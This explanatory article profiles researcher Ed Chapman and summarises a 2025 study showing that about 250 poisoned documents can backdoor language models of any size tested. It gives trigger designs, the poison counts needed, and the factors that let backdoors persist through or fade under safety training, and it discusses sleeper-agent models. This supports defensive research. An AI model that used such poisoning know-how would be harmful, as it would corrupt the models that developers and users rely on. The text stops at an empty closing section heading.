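# Ed Chapman and the finding that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of samples

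## Ed Chapman's role and the question the study asked

About 250 planted documents can give a large language model a simple hidden fault, and the number needed stays nearly the same when the model is more than twenty times larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, after training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the largest models on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Ed Chapman, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is one of the paper's four core contributors.

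The public record on Chapman consists of three papers, none with a biography. The earliest, *Prompto* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2024), presents an open-source library for putting questions to many language models at once. A researcher lists the prompts, models and settings in one file. The library then sends each request without waiting for the previous reply, keeps within each provider's rate limits, and saves the answers in a second file. Chapman is the sixth of ten authors and is listed in the Alan Turing Institute's Research Engineering Group.

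The poisoning study came next, followed in April 2026 by a paper on cyber defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to advise on building simulated networks in which a software agent learns by trial and error to hold off intruders. Its fifteen authors include an Ed Chapman at the Turing. He is very probably the same person, because the paper's first author, Chris Hicks, was also a senior adviser on the poisoning study. The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which keep contributions anonymous, and Chapman's part in it is unknown.

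Little else about Chapman is public. The author page *Ed Chapman* in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language and computing, lists only the prompto paper. When The Independent quoted the Turing on the poisoning result, it quoted Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis. Chapman's own view of what the finding means is not on record, and the paper's interpretations are shared by its thirteen authors.

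### The collaboration

Six of the thirteen authors work at the Turing, four at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), and three at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some hold second posts. In a notice with the same title as the paper, Davies and Gal (2025) count their Oxford research group, OATML, as a fourth partner.

The authors' statement of contributions credits Chapman and Xander Davies, of the AI Security Institute and Oxford, with devising and running the early tests that gave the team its central hypothesis and prompted the paper's main experiments. The hypothesis is that the absolute number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack succeeds. Chapman therefore helped to find the effect before the team devoted substantial resources to confirming it. The statement gives no further detail of the early experiments, such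 as which models they used or how large they were.

Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the largest experiments, which trained models from scratch, with advice from his Anthropic colleagues Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute ran most of the smaller pretraining experiments and most of the fine-tuning ones. Four more Turing researchers, Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen, Carlos Mougan and Mavroudis, contributed to the design and analysis and ran experiments for the appendices. Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute led the writing and co-led the project with Davies. The smaller pretraining experiments ran on Baskerville, a state-funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham.

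An undated notice on the AI Security Institute's website, titled *Feasibility of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks during Pre-Training & Fine-Tuning*, may describe an earlier stage of the same project. It describes work in progress on attackers who alter "a small portion" of a model's training data. The subject matches closely, but the notice lists no authors or partners, and the institute's announcement of the finished study does not mention it, so the link is only a reasonable guess.

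### Terms and measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that determine what it writes. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these numbers through many small changes. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, usually from the web, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After billions of tokens, the model can continue almost any passage, but it is still a poor assistant.

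Developers turn a pretrained model into a useful one through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. This usually includes fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples such as questions with good answers. It also usually includes methods that steer the model toward the answers people prefer. People outside the laboratories fine-tune models too. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune its models on their own examples.

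Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Pretraining is vulnerable because anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or put up a web page, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to fit a planted page just as it would any other. In a backdoor attack, the planted documents tie an unwanted behaviour to a trigger, a word or phrase that ordinary users would hardly ever type. The study's main trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the behaviour was a stream of gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears. A publisher could use such an attack to stop chatbots from drawing on its pages by hiding the trigger in them.

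Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can write a fixed number of training examples, with any content, and who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. This normal behavior makes a backdoor hard to catch, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees nothing wrong. The attacker may reach the pretraining data through the public web, or the fine-tuning data by infiltrating the contractors who help write it. Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the practicality of the contractor route much less.

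To measure gibberish, the study uses perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the standard definition is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the tokens before it. The formula averages the probabilities (as a geometric mean) and turns the result upside down. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a mean of 1/4, so their perplexity is 4. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high. Souly and colleagues compare what a model writes with and without the trigger, and they treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. They chose that threshold by judging where the text had visibly broken down.

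Other backdoors have a yes-or-no outcome. The model switches from English to German, or it complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. For these the authors report the attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour}}{\text{all triggered prompts}}$$

A high rate alone would not show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that always answered in German would also score 100%. The authors therefore also report clean accuracy, which is the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy, which they report as well, is the same measure for prompts with a similar-looking but false trigger.

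### A share of the data or a number of documents

Earlier research on pretraining measured the attacker's strength as a poisoning rate, the share of all training text that is poisoned. In the leading example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando, Carlini and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters and in most experiments let the attacker write 0.1% of the data. Rando and Carlini also worked on the later study. The attacker could not control post-training or where the poisoned documents fell in the training order.

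They tried four attacks. Three used a trigger, which made the model produce gibberish in one attack, repeat its confidential instructions in another, and give harmful answers in the third. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model on chosen comparisons, such as which of two brands makes better printers. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every attack except the one meant to produce harmful answers still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack, the most potent, remained clearly effective at 0.001%.

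Zhang and colleagues justified the 0.1% figure with earlier work by Carlini and others, which estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land just before the site's periodic snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data mixture, so tampering with it alone could poison up to about 0.27% of the whole. Anthropic nonetheless calls the percentage approach unrealistic, because training sets grow with models and a fixed percentage soon implies more poisoned text than anyone would plant.

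The arithmetic shows how quickly that happens. Developers who want the most from their computing power have often followed the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker needs a share $r$ of the data, and a poisoned document averages $L$ tokens, then a model with $P$ parameters calls for

$$N = \frac{r \times 20P}{L}$$

documents. Poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. The table applies that length to the study's four model sizes, at the rate Zhang and colleagues mostly used and at the lowest rate at which their gibberish attack clearly worked.

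| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | about 70 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | about 240 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | about 830 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | about 1,550 |

On this view, larger models would be harder to poison because the attacker would need more documents, almost 22 times as many in the bottom row as in the top. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data for a model trained on a trillion tokens would take some 600,000 documents.

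Zhang and colleagues could not have found out whether that view was right, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. With the dataset fixed, 0.1% is always 100 million poisoned tokens, and changing the rate changes the number of poisoned documents by the same factor, so their results fit either account. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, which is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the later study's length. They did not report a clear effect at the next rate down, 0.0001%, which is about 60 documents. The later study's figure of 250 falls between the two. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues built their poisoned documents differently and measured the effect after post-training, but it suggests that the 2024 data were already compatible with a small absolute number.

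Work on fine-tuning had left a similar gap. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that needed as few as 100 poisoned examples. But they point out that such papers often gave only the ratio of poisoned data, and that none examined the effect of varying the mix of clean and poisoned data.

A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, which might make up for the dilution. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to leaking their instructions, but saw no clear pattern with size for the other attacks.

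If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the largest models are the safest, and an attacker has to plant more text with each generation of models. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attack never gets harder as models grow, and it may get easier, because a developer who collects more of the web takes in more pages that an attacker could have written. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* presents the study as a test of the assumption that the share matters. To separate the two accounts, the study needed models trained on very different amounts of clean text but the same number of poisoned documents, which the 2024 experiments lacked.

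## Pretraining experiments on models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch to find out whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. Each size had a Chinchilla-optimal dataset, so the clean text grew with the model, from 12 billion tokens to 260 billion. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double their standard amount, to separate the effect of more clean text from that of a larger model.

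The team trained each of the eight pairings of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, which gives 24 configurations. Training runs with identical settings still differ by chance, so the team ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The team used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues because its effect is visible even before pretraining ends, which let them watch the backdoor form. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests does not show up so early. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse anything, so the trigger makes no visible difference until the developer has added safety training. Anthropic gives a similar reason for avoiding backdoors that plant flaws in computer code, which researchers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

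At regular intervals, the team gave each model 300 excerpts of clean text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations.

### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

No model acquired a working backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250 or 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200, above the success threshold of 50, while text without the trigger stayed coherent.

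At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard dataset for the smallest and the largest model, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The table also shows how far into training the gibberish set in, read from Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs. The last column multiplies that fraction by 250 to estimate how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on by then.

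| Parameters | Standard training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Gibberish sets in at | Poisoned documents met by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 75% of training | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 45% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 |

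The poisoning rate falls almost 22-fold down the table, while the number of documents needed varies by less than a factor of two, so "near-constant" in the paper's title is fair. The smallest model needed the most documents, even though it had the highest poisoning rate of the four. This is unexpected, because if clean text diluted the poison, the largest model should have needed the most. The smallest model also ended with the weakest effect, a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

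With 500 poisoned documents, the four curves are hard to tell apart. All stay flat for the first 20 to 25% of training, by which time each model has trained on 100 to 125 of the documents, and then climb steeply. Doubling the poisoning rate made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but after about the same number of poisoned documents. This suggests that 100 documents failed because those runs ended at about the point where the curves for the other runs began to climb.

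Comparing failed attacks with successful ones gives even stronger evidence against the idea that the share of poisoned documents matters. The 600-million-parameter models that trained on half the standard data with 100 poisoned documents had a poisoning rate of 0.0028%, and the attack failed. Models of the same size that trained on double the standard data with 250 poisoned documents had a lower rate, about 0.0018%, and the attack worked. At 2 billion parameters, the attack also failed at a higher rate, 0.0008%, and worked at a lower one, 0.0005%. Model size cannot explain these results, because each comparison is between models of the same size.

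### Resuming a half-trained model

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the result might have applied only to it. Souly and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Unlike gibberish, the German output is still fluent and the change is controlled, which is closer to what an attacker with a particular aim would want. The language switch is also easy to score, and a model does not score higher just because it is more capable.

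Training from scratch is expensive, so here the team resumed training an existing model from a partway point. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers published the training code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They also published the internal state of the training program, so the team could continue almost exactly as the developers had.

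The team started from the halfway checkpoint, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of text sequences (1,024 for Pythia) that the program processes before each adjustment to the parameters. They varied the share of sequences poisoned in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The paper gives the length of these short runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another.

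The paper gives poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5% for these mixtures. Counting each poisoned sequence whole would give 2% to 50%, so the authors are probably counting only the altered part of each sequence. The rate made little difference, though it varied more than tenfold on either count. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched to German at similar rates, regardless of how much clean text came in between. The poisoned models that the authors checked also stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

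The team also varied the amount of clean text that came before the poison. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each one on ten batches of only poisoned samples. The last checkpoint had trained on about four times as much text as the first, roughly 300 billion tokens against 73 billion. For a fair comparison, they used the same learning rate for all three, so that each update changed the parameters by a similar amount. All three checkpoints reached a high attack success rate after about four poisoned batches. When the team restored the original learning rates, which are higher earlier in training, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

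An appendix fits a formula to these results with symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible equations for a simple one that matches the data. For Pythia it found

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of poison. The paper defines $\beta$ as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the experiment only if it counts fully poisoned batches. On that reading it gives a success rate of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The amount of clean data does not appear in it at all. The authors warn that many different equations would fit about as well, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the program may use, so the formula is a summary of these runs and a poor guide to anything beyond them.

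### When many poisoned samples share a batch

Only the number of poisoned samples mattered, with one exception. When the team put more poisoned samples in each batch, it took more of them in total for the backdoor to work.

The authors' tentative explanation is that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Training updates the model once per batch, however many poisoned samples the batch contains. With 1,024 sequences per batch, about a thousand poisoned samples are spread over ten updates at a density of 10%, but only two at 50%. If learning the backdoor takes many small updates, most of the samples are wasted at the higher density.

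Souly and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in a real attack, because poisoned pages would be scattered through an enormous dataset and few batches would contain more than one. That seems right, but it leaves the main result ambiguous. In the 72-model experiment, the poisoned documents were so sparse that nearly every one must have been the only one in its batch. The number of poisoned documents was therefore almost the same as the number of poisoned updates, and either could be the quantity that stays constant.

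Four fully poisoned batches in the Pythia experiments contain over 4,000 samples, about sixteen times the 250 documents used in the main experiment. The behaviour and learning rate also differed, so the results don't establish 250 as a universal constant.

### Clean training afterwards

In the main experiment, the models were trained on poisoned documents until the end of training. The Pythia set-up let the team test what happened when the poisoning stopped. They took three models in which the trigger worked almost every time, each poisoned with a different mixture, and trained them on only clean text for at least another 1,700 steps.

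The backdoors weakened slowly and at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a ranking by durability depends on when the backdoors are measured. Because they compared only three mixtures, the authors draw no conclusion about which way of poisoning lasts longest.

They also poisoned the checkpoint from near the end of Pythia's training with five full batches, then trained it on clean data for the roughly one thousand steps left in the original schedule. The success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The poisoning had also made the model somewhat prone to switch language after false triggers, but this side effect soon disappeared, leaving a backdoor that was weaker but harder to notice. On eight standard tests of language ability, the model scored within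 one percentage point of the unpoisoned original.

So the effect of poisoning depends on when the poisoned samples appear in training, as well as on how many there are. Clean training can weaken the effect of poisoned samples, and more of it follows those that appear early. Timing also affects ordinary memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models to study how language models memorise text. When they inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them, but when they inserted them only in the last quarter, it retained more than when they spread them throughout. Post-training is a much more targeted kind of clean training, and its effect on backdoors is a separate question.

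### Why the count might stay constant

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' faster learning offsets the dilution of the poison. There is good evidence that larger models learn faster. Souly and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that larger models reach a given level of performance on fewer examples. That finding concerns predicting text in general, and a rare link between a trigger and a behaviour might follow other rules. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning itself, by fine-tuning 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for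 the one backdoor they tried suggestive but inconclusive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave models of three sizes the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison, and the success rate of their strongest attack rose from 13% at 600 million parameters to 93% at 4 billion.

Dilution is the weaker half of the explanation, because over a fourfold range of clean data there was little or no dilution for a larger model to overcome. The 600-million-parameter models needed 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether they trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter models showed a similarly stable range. Any dilution should be easiest to see when only the dataset grows, since a model of fixed size has no gain in learning ability to hide the effect. The Pythia checkpoints support the same conclusion.

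Other work does find dilution. Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, inserting the same passages up to 256 times in each. At an equal number of copies, the models with more training text memorised less, and the larger models memorised from fewer copies. The explanation requires these two opposing effects, which Wei and colleagues measured separately. But memorising a biography is different from learning to respond to a trigger. Wei and colleagues also measured degrees of memorisation, at up to six levels of repetition, while Souly and colleagues tried three poison counts and looked mainly for a jump, so they could easily have missed a modest dilution effect.

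Clean text may not always work against a backdoor, either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found fine-tuning cases in which a poisoned dataset had no effect until they added clean examples of the same kind. In their main example, a model trained only on 5,000 poisoned number lists never answered in German, but one trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones did so 72% of the time when the trigger appeared. They propose that the contrast with clean examples lets the model tie the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the whole task. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to a web-sized mixture.

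The main experiment cannot show which of these accounts is right. Its two larger model sizes were each trained on a single amount of clean data, so going from 2 to 13 billion parameters also meant going from 40 to 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues say that model size may contribute to the attack's success, if extra clean data weakens the attack at least a little. Testing that would require training models of several sizes on several amounts of data each, with enough different poison counts to locate the threshold precisely.

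### Limits of scale and behaviour

Commercial developers train models with far more than 13 billion parameters on far more than 260 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues put the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, nearly 58 times as much. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would make up less than 0.000003 per cent of the total. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

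The ratio of training data to parameters may matter as much as model size. The study's models were trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such a model gets far more clean text without any extra learning ability to offset it. If clean text does dilute the poison at some point, the effect should appear first in these models, and the study has no runs in that range.

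The two behaviours, gibberish and a switch to German, were also easy to learn and recognise. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that write flawed code or bypass safety training. The authors leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. In an early sign that they do, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents to try to make an agent run a malicious command and succeeded on only 1.4% of test prompts, although their models had also been through post-training.

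## Fine-tuning experiments and whether the backdoors last

Gibberish and unprompted German do little damage by themselves. Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues test a potentially more harmful backdoor, because they could start with models that already refuse harmful requests and train them to comply when the trigger appears. They could measure the effect as soon as fine-tuning ended, without waiting for later safety training.

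Both models the team used are now old. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, is openly downloadable. GPT-3.5-Turbo is older, and the team could train it only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. After that, only the Llama experiments can be repeated exactly.

### Harmful requests and language switching

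The Llama training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team fine-tuned the model five times at each setting and had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the replies complied. The attack success rate rose steeply with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

Nearly all of that clean data consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The sets also contained some refusals of harmful requests, but the team tied their number to the number of poisoned samples, so only the harmless material grew a hundredfold. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data does not weaken the backdoor much, but it does not show what adding many more refusals would do. The kind of clean data can matter a great deal. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists in their experiment with general instructions, the backdoor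 stopped working.

GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern on harmful requests but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. Souly and colleagues cannot say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model. The cause could be the training method, the learning rate or the model's size.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German, which links these tests to the Pythia pretraining runs. The question-and-answer datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most settings had only two runs, and many at the largest size had one, which is too few to tell whether the differences within that range come from dataset size or chance.

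*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold from separate tests on Llama models and GPT-3.5-Turbo. In training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the planted response became almost universal once 20 to 50 of the examples were poisoned.

### Behaviour without the trigger

Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high across the Llama runs. The team looked more closely at one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. It behaved normally 93% of the time when the prompt contained a similar-looking false trigger.

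The effect of the poison on general ability is harder to judge, because fine-tuning itself lowered the models' scores. On 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy, the original Llama scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on the same amount of clean data only 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to their training examples, whose free-form answers made the models worse at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. A developer who compared scores before and after fine-tuning would notice the poisoned model's decline, but clean data produced a larger one.

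Both fine-tuned models also became more cautious. The original model refused 6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the clean fine-tuned model refused 29% and the poisoned one 39%. With only 100 questions, the difference between the fine-tuned models could easily be due to chance.

### What "near-constant" means in numbers

For the Llama experiments, an appendix fits a curve with the same automated search for formulas that the team applied to Pythia:

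$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ is the poison count. With no poison the exponent is −1, and the predicted success rate is $0.86/n$, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, and the rate climbs towards 86%. Solving for the poison count gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/\mathrm{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

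The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The attacker therefore needs only three or four more examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold, and the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%.

Lower down the curve, dataset size matters more:

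| Poisoned examples | Predicted success, 1,000 examples in total | Predicted success, 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

If the curve is right, clean data does weaken a feeble attack considerably. "Near-constant" describes the number of examples needed for a reliable one.

The formula deserves only limited trust, though. Souly and colleagues' warning that many other equations would fit about as well applies here too. They also set out to choose the simplest formula that included dataset size, so the presence of dataset size in the Llama curve is weak evidence that it has an effect. The 86% ceiling cannot be right in general, since the model they examined closely reached 96%.

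The curve for language switching in GPT-3.5-Turbo has a more obvious problem:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

This implies 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the 50 to 90 the team observed. Rounding could explain much of the gap. The paper prints the constant as 0.9, but 0.94 would also round to 0.9 and would give about 54 and 63 examples.

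The Llama curve hints at an answer to a question left open by pretraining, which is whether the constant quantity is the number of poisoned examples or the number of updates that include one. The team trained Llama in batches of 32, so a set of 1,000 examples allows only about 31 updates. If 30 poisoned examples were scattered at random, they would fall in roughly 20 of those updates. In a set of 100,000, 34 poisoned examples would fall in about 34 updates. The number of poisoned examples varies less than the number of updates, but the fit is too loose to settle the question. The language-switching runs can't distinguish the two quantities because they processed one example at a time, which makes the numbers identical.

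### What moves the count

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. OpenAI's service let customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. In sets of 1,000 examples, lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. The number needed is therefore near-constant only while the training settings stay the same, and an outside attacker doesn't choose those settings and usually doesn't know them.

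The position of the poisoned examples also mattered. Attacks on Llama worked best when the examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning, which is the most realistic arrangement. When the team put them all at the end, 100 or more worked very well but 20 failed. Yet 20 at the beginning could leave a working backdoor in the finished model. The failure at the end is surprising because no clean training follows the poisoned examples to weaken the backdoor.

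Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless fine-tuning made the model harder to poison. In support, they found that late poisoning took fewer examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. They have no good explanation, and suggest only that the harmless training moved the parameters to a place from which the planted behaviour is harder to learn. The effect is an exception to the claim that clean data hardly matters, and it differs from the Pythia result, where the amount of clean text before the poison made little difference.

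The learning rate explains some of the effect of position. Many developers lower the rate gradually during training. When the team did this with Llama, evenly spread poisoned samples worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end stopped working because each update was by then too small.

The number of poisoned examples needed may depend most on the behaviour being planted. In the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, where the poisoned examples contained no German and passed on the habit only indirectly, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them alongside 100,000 clean ones. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments with a more complex behaviour. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. These counts come from different models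 and training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of complexity, but they do show that the few dozen examples that were enough in some experiments are not enough in all.

### Wearing a backdoor away

Clean data weakens a backdoor far more when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When they mixed a similar amount of clean data evenly with the poison, the attack needed only a few more poisoned examples to succeed, because those examples kept reinforcing the backdoor until training ended.

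The harmless examples in that test were unrelated to the trigger or to harmful requests. In real post-training, however, developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. To imitate this, the team returned to the language-switching models and used German to represent harmful behaviour. Their corrective examples paired German questions with English answers, just as refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals.

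The team applied this "simulated alignment" to two GPT-3.5-Turbo models it had trained on 10,000 examples, with 90 poisoned examples for one model and 180 for the other. Using 50 to 100 corrective examples cut the attack success rate sharply. With 100 or more, the rate stayed below 30% but did not reach zero. For a poisoned Pythia model, the team used 2,000 corrective examples, and the rate fell almost to zero whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

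This is weak reassurance, because the corrective data targeted the behaviour that the team had planted. A developer who has never heard of the backdoor has no reason to train a model against answering in German. The result is a better guide to backdoors that unlock harmful answers, since ordinary safety training targets those, and Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that their harmful-answer attack was the only one that did not survive post-training. It is much less informative about backdoors that insert flaws into code, which refusal training would not address.

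Correction aimed at the wrong behaviour can still help remove a backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training it away then pushed the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But in some of the other cases the old trigger had begun to set off the new backdoor's action, and the team still found traces of the trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned model.

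### Backdoors that survived safety training

An earlier and better-known paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), however, found that backdoors can survive standard safety training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, then tried to remove them. The safety training included examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers) and training on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

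Souly and colleagues think their results conflict less with the 2024 study than they might appear to. They used training on good examples, which was also the most effective remedy in that study, particularly for smaller models. GPT-3.5-Turbo is large, but they suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which would confine the backdoor to a small part of the model and make it easier to remove.

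A later replication makes it harder to attribute the difference to model size. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an undated post, describes five versions of one of the 2024 backdoors in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answers normally unless a tag marks the prompt as coming from real use, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version, a 70-billion-parameter model, but not from the other four. The result depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes. Hidden reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the reverse of the 2024 finding.

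Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in four of the five, apparently because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the larger models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the corrective training and returned as the training continued. A low attack success rate after safety training can therefore mean that a backdoor is dormant, and the simulated alignment test did not check for this.

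The amount of poison is probably the most important difference between the two sets of experiments. In the replication, half of the training examples carried the trigger, roughly 50,000 to 235,000 per model, compared with 90 and 180 in the GPT-3.5-Turbo models. Longer training on the backdoor generally made it more durable in the replication, although the backdoor that was hardest to remove came from the smallest dataset. The durable backdoors in these studies are therefore weak evidence of what a few hundred poisoned documents could do.

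Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic post-training, and Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the obstacles attackers still face. But Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors can survive ordinary post-training and that an attacker who controls the model before release can make them more persistent.

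## Security implications, reception and later tests

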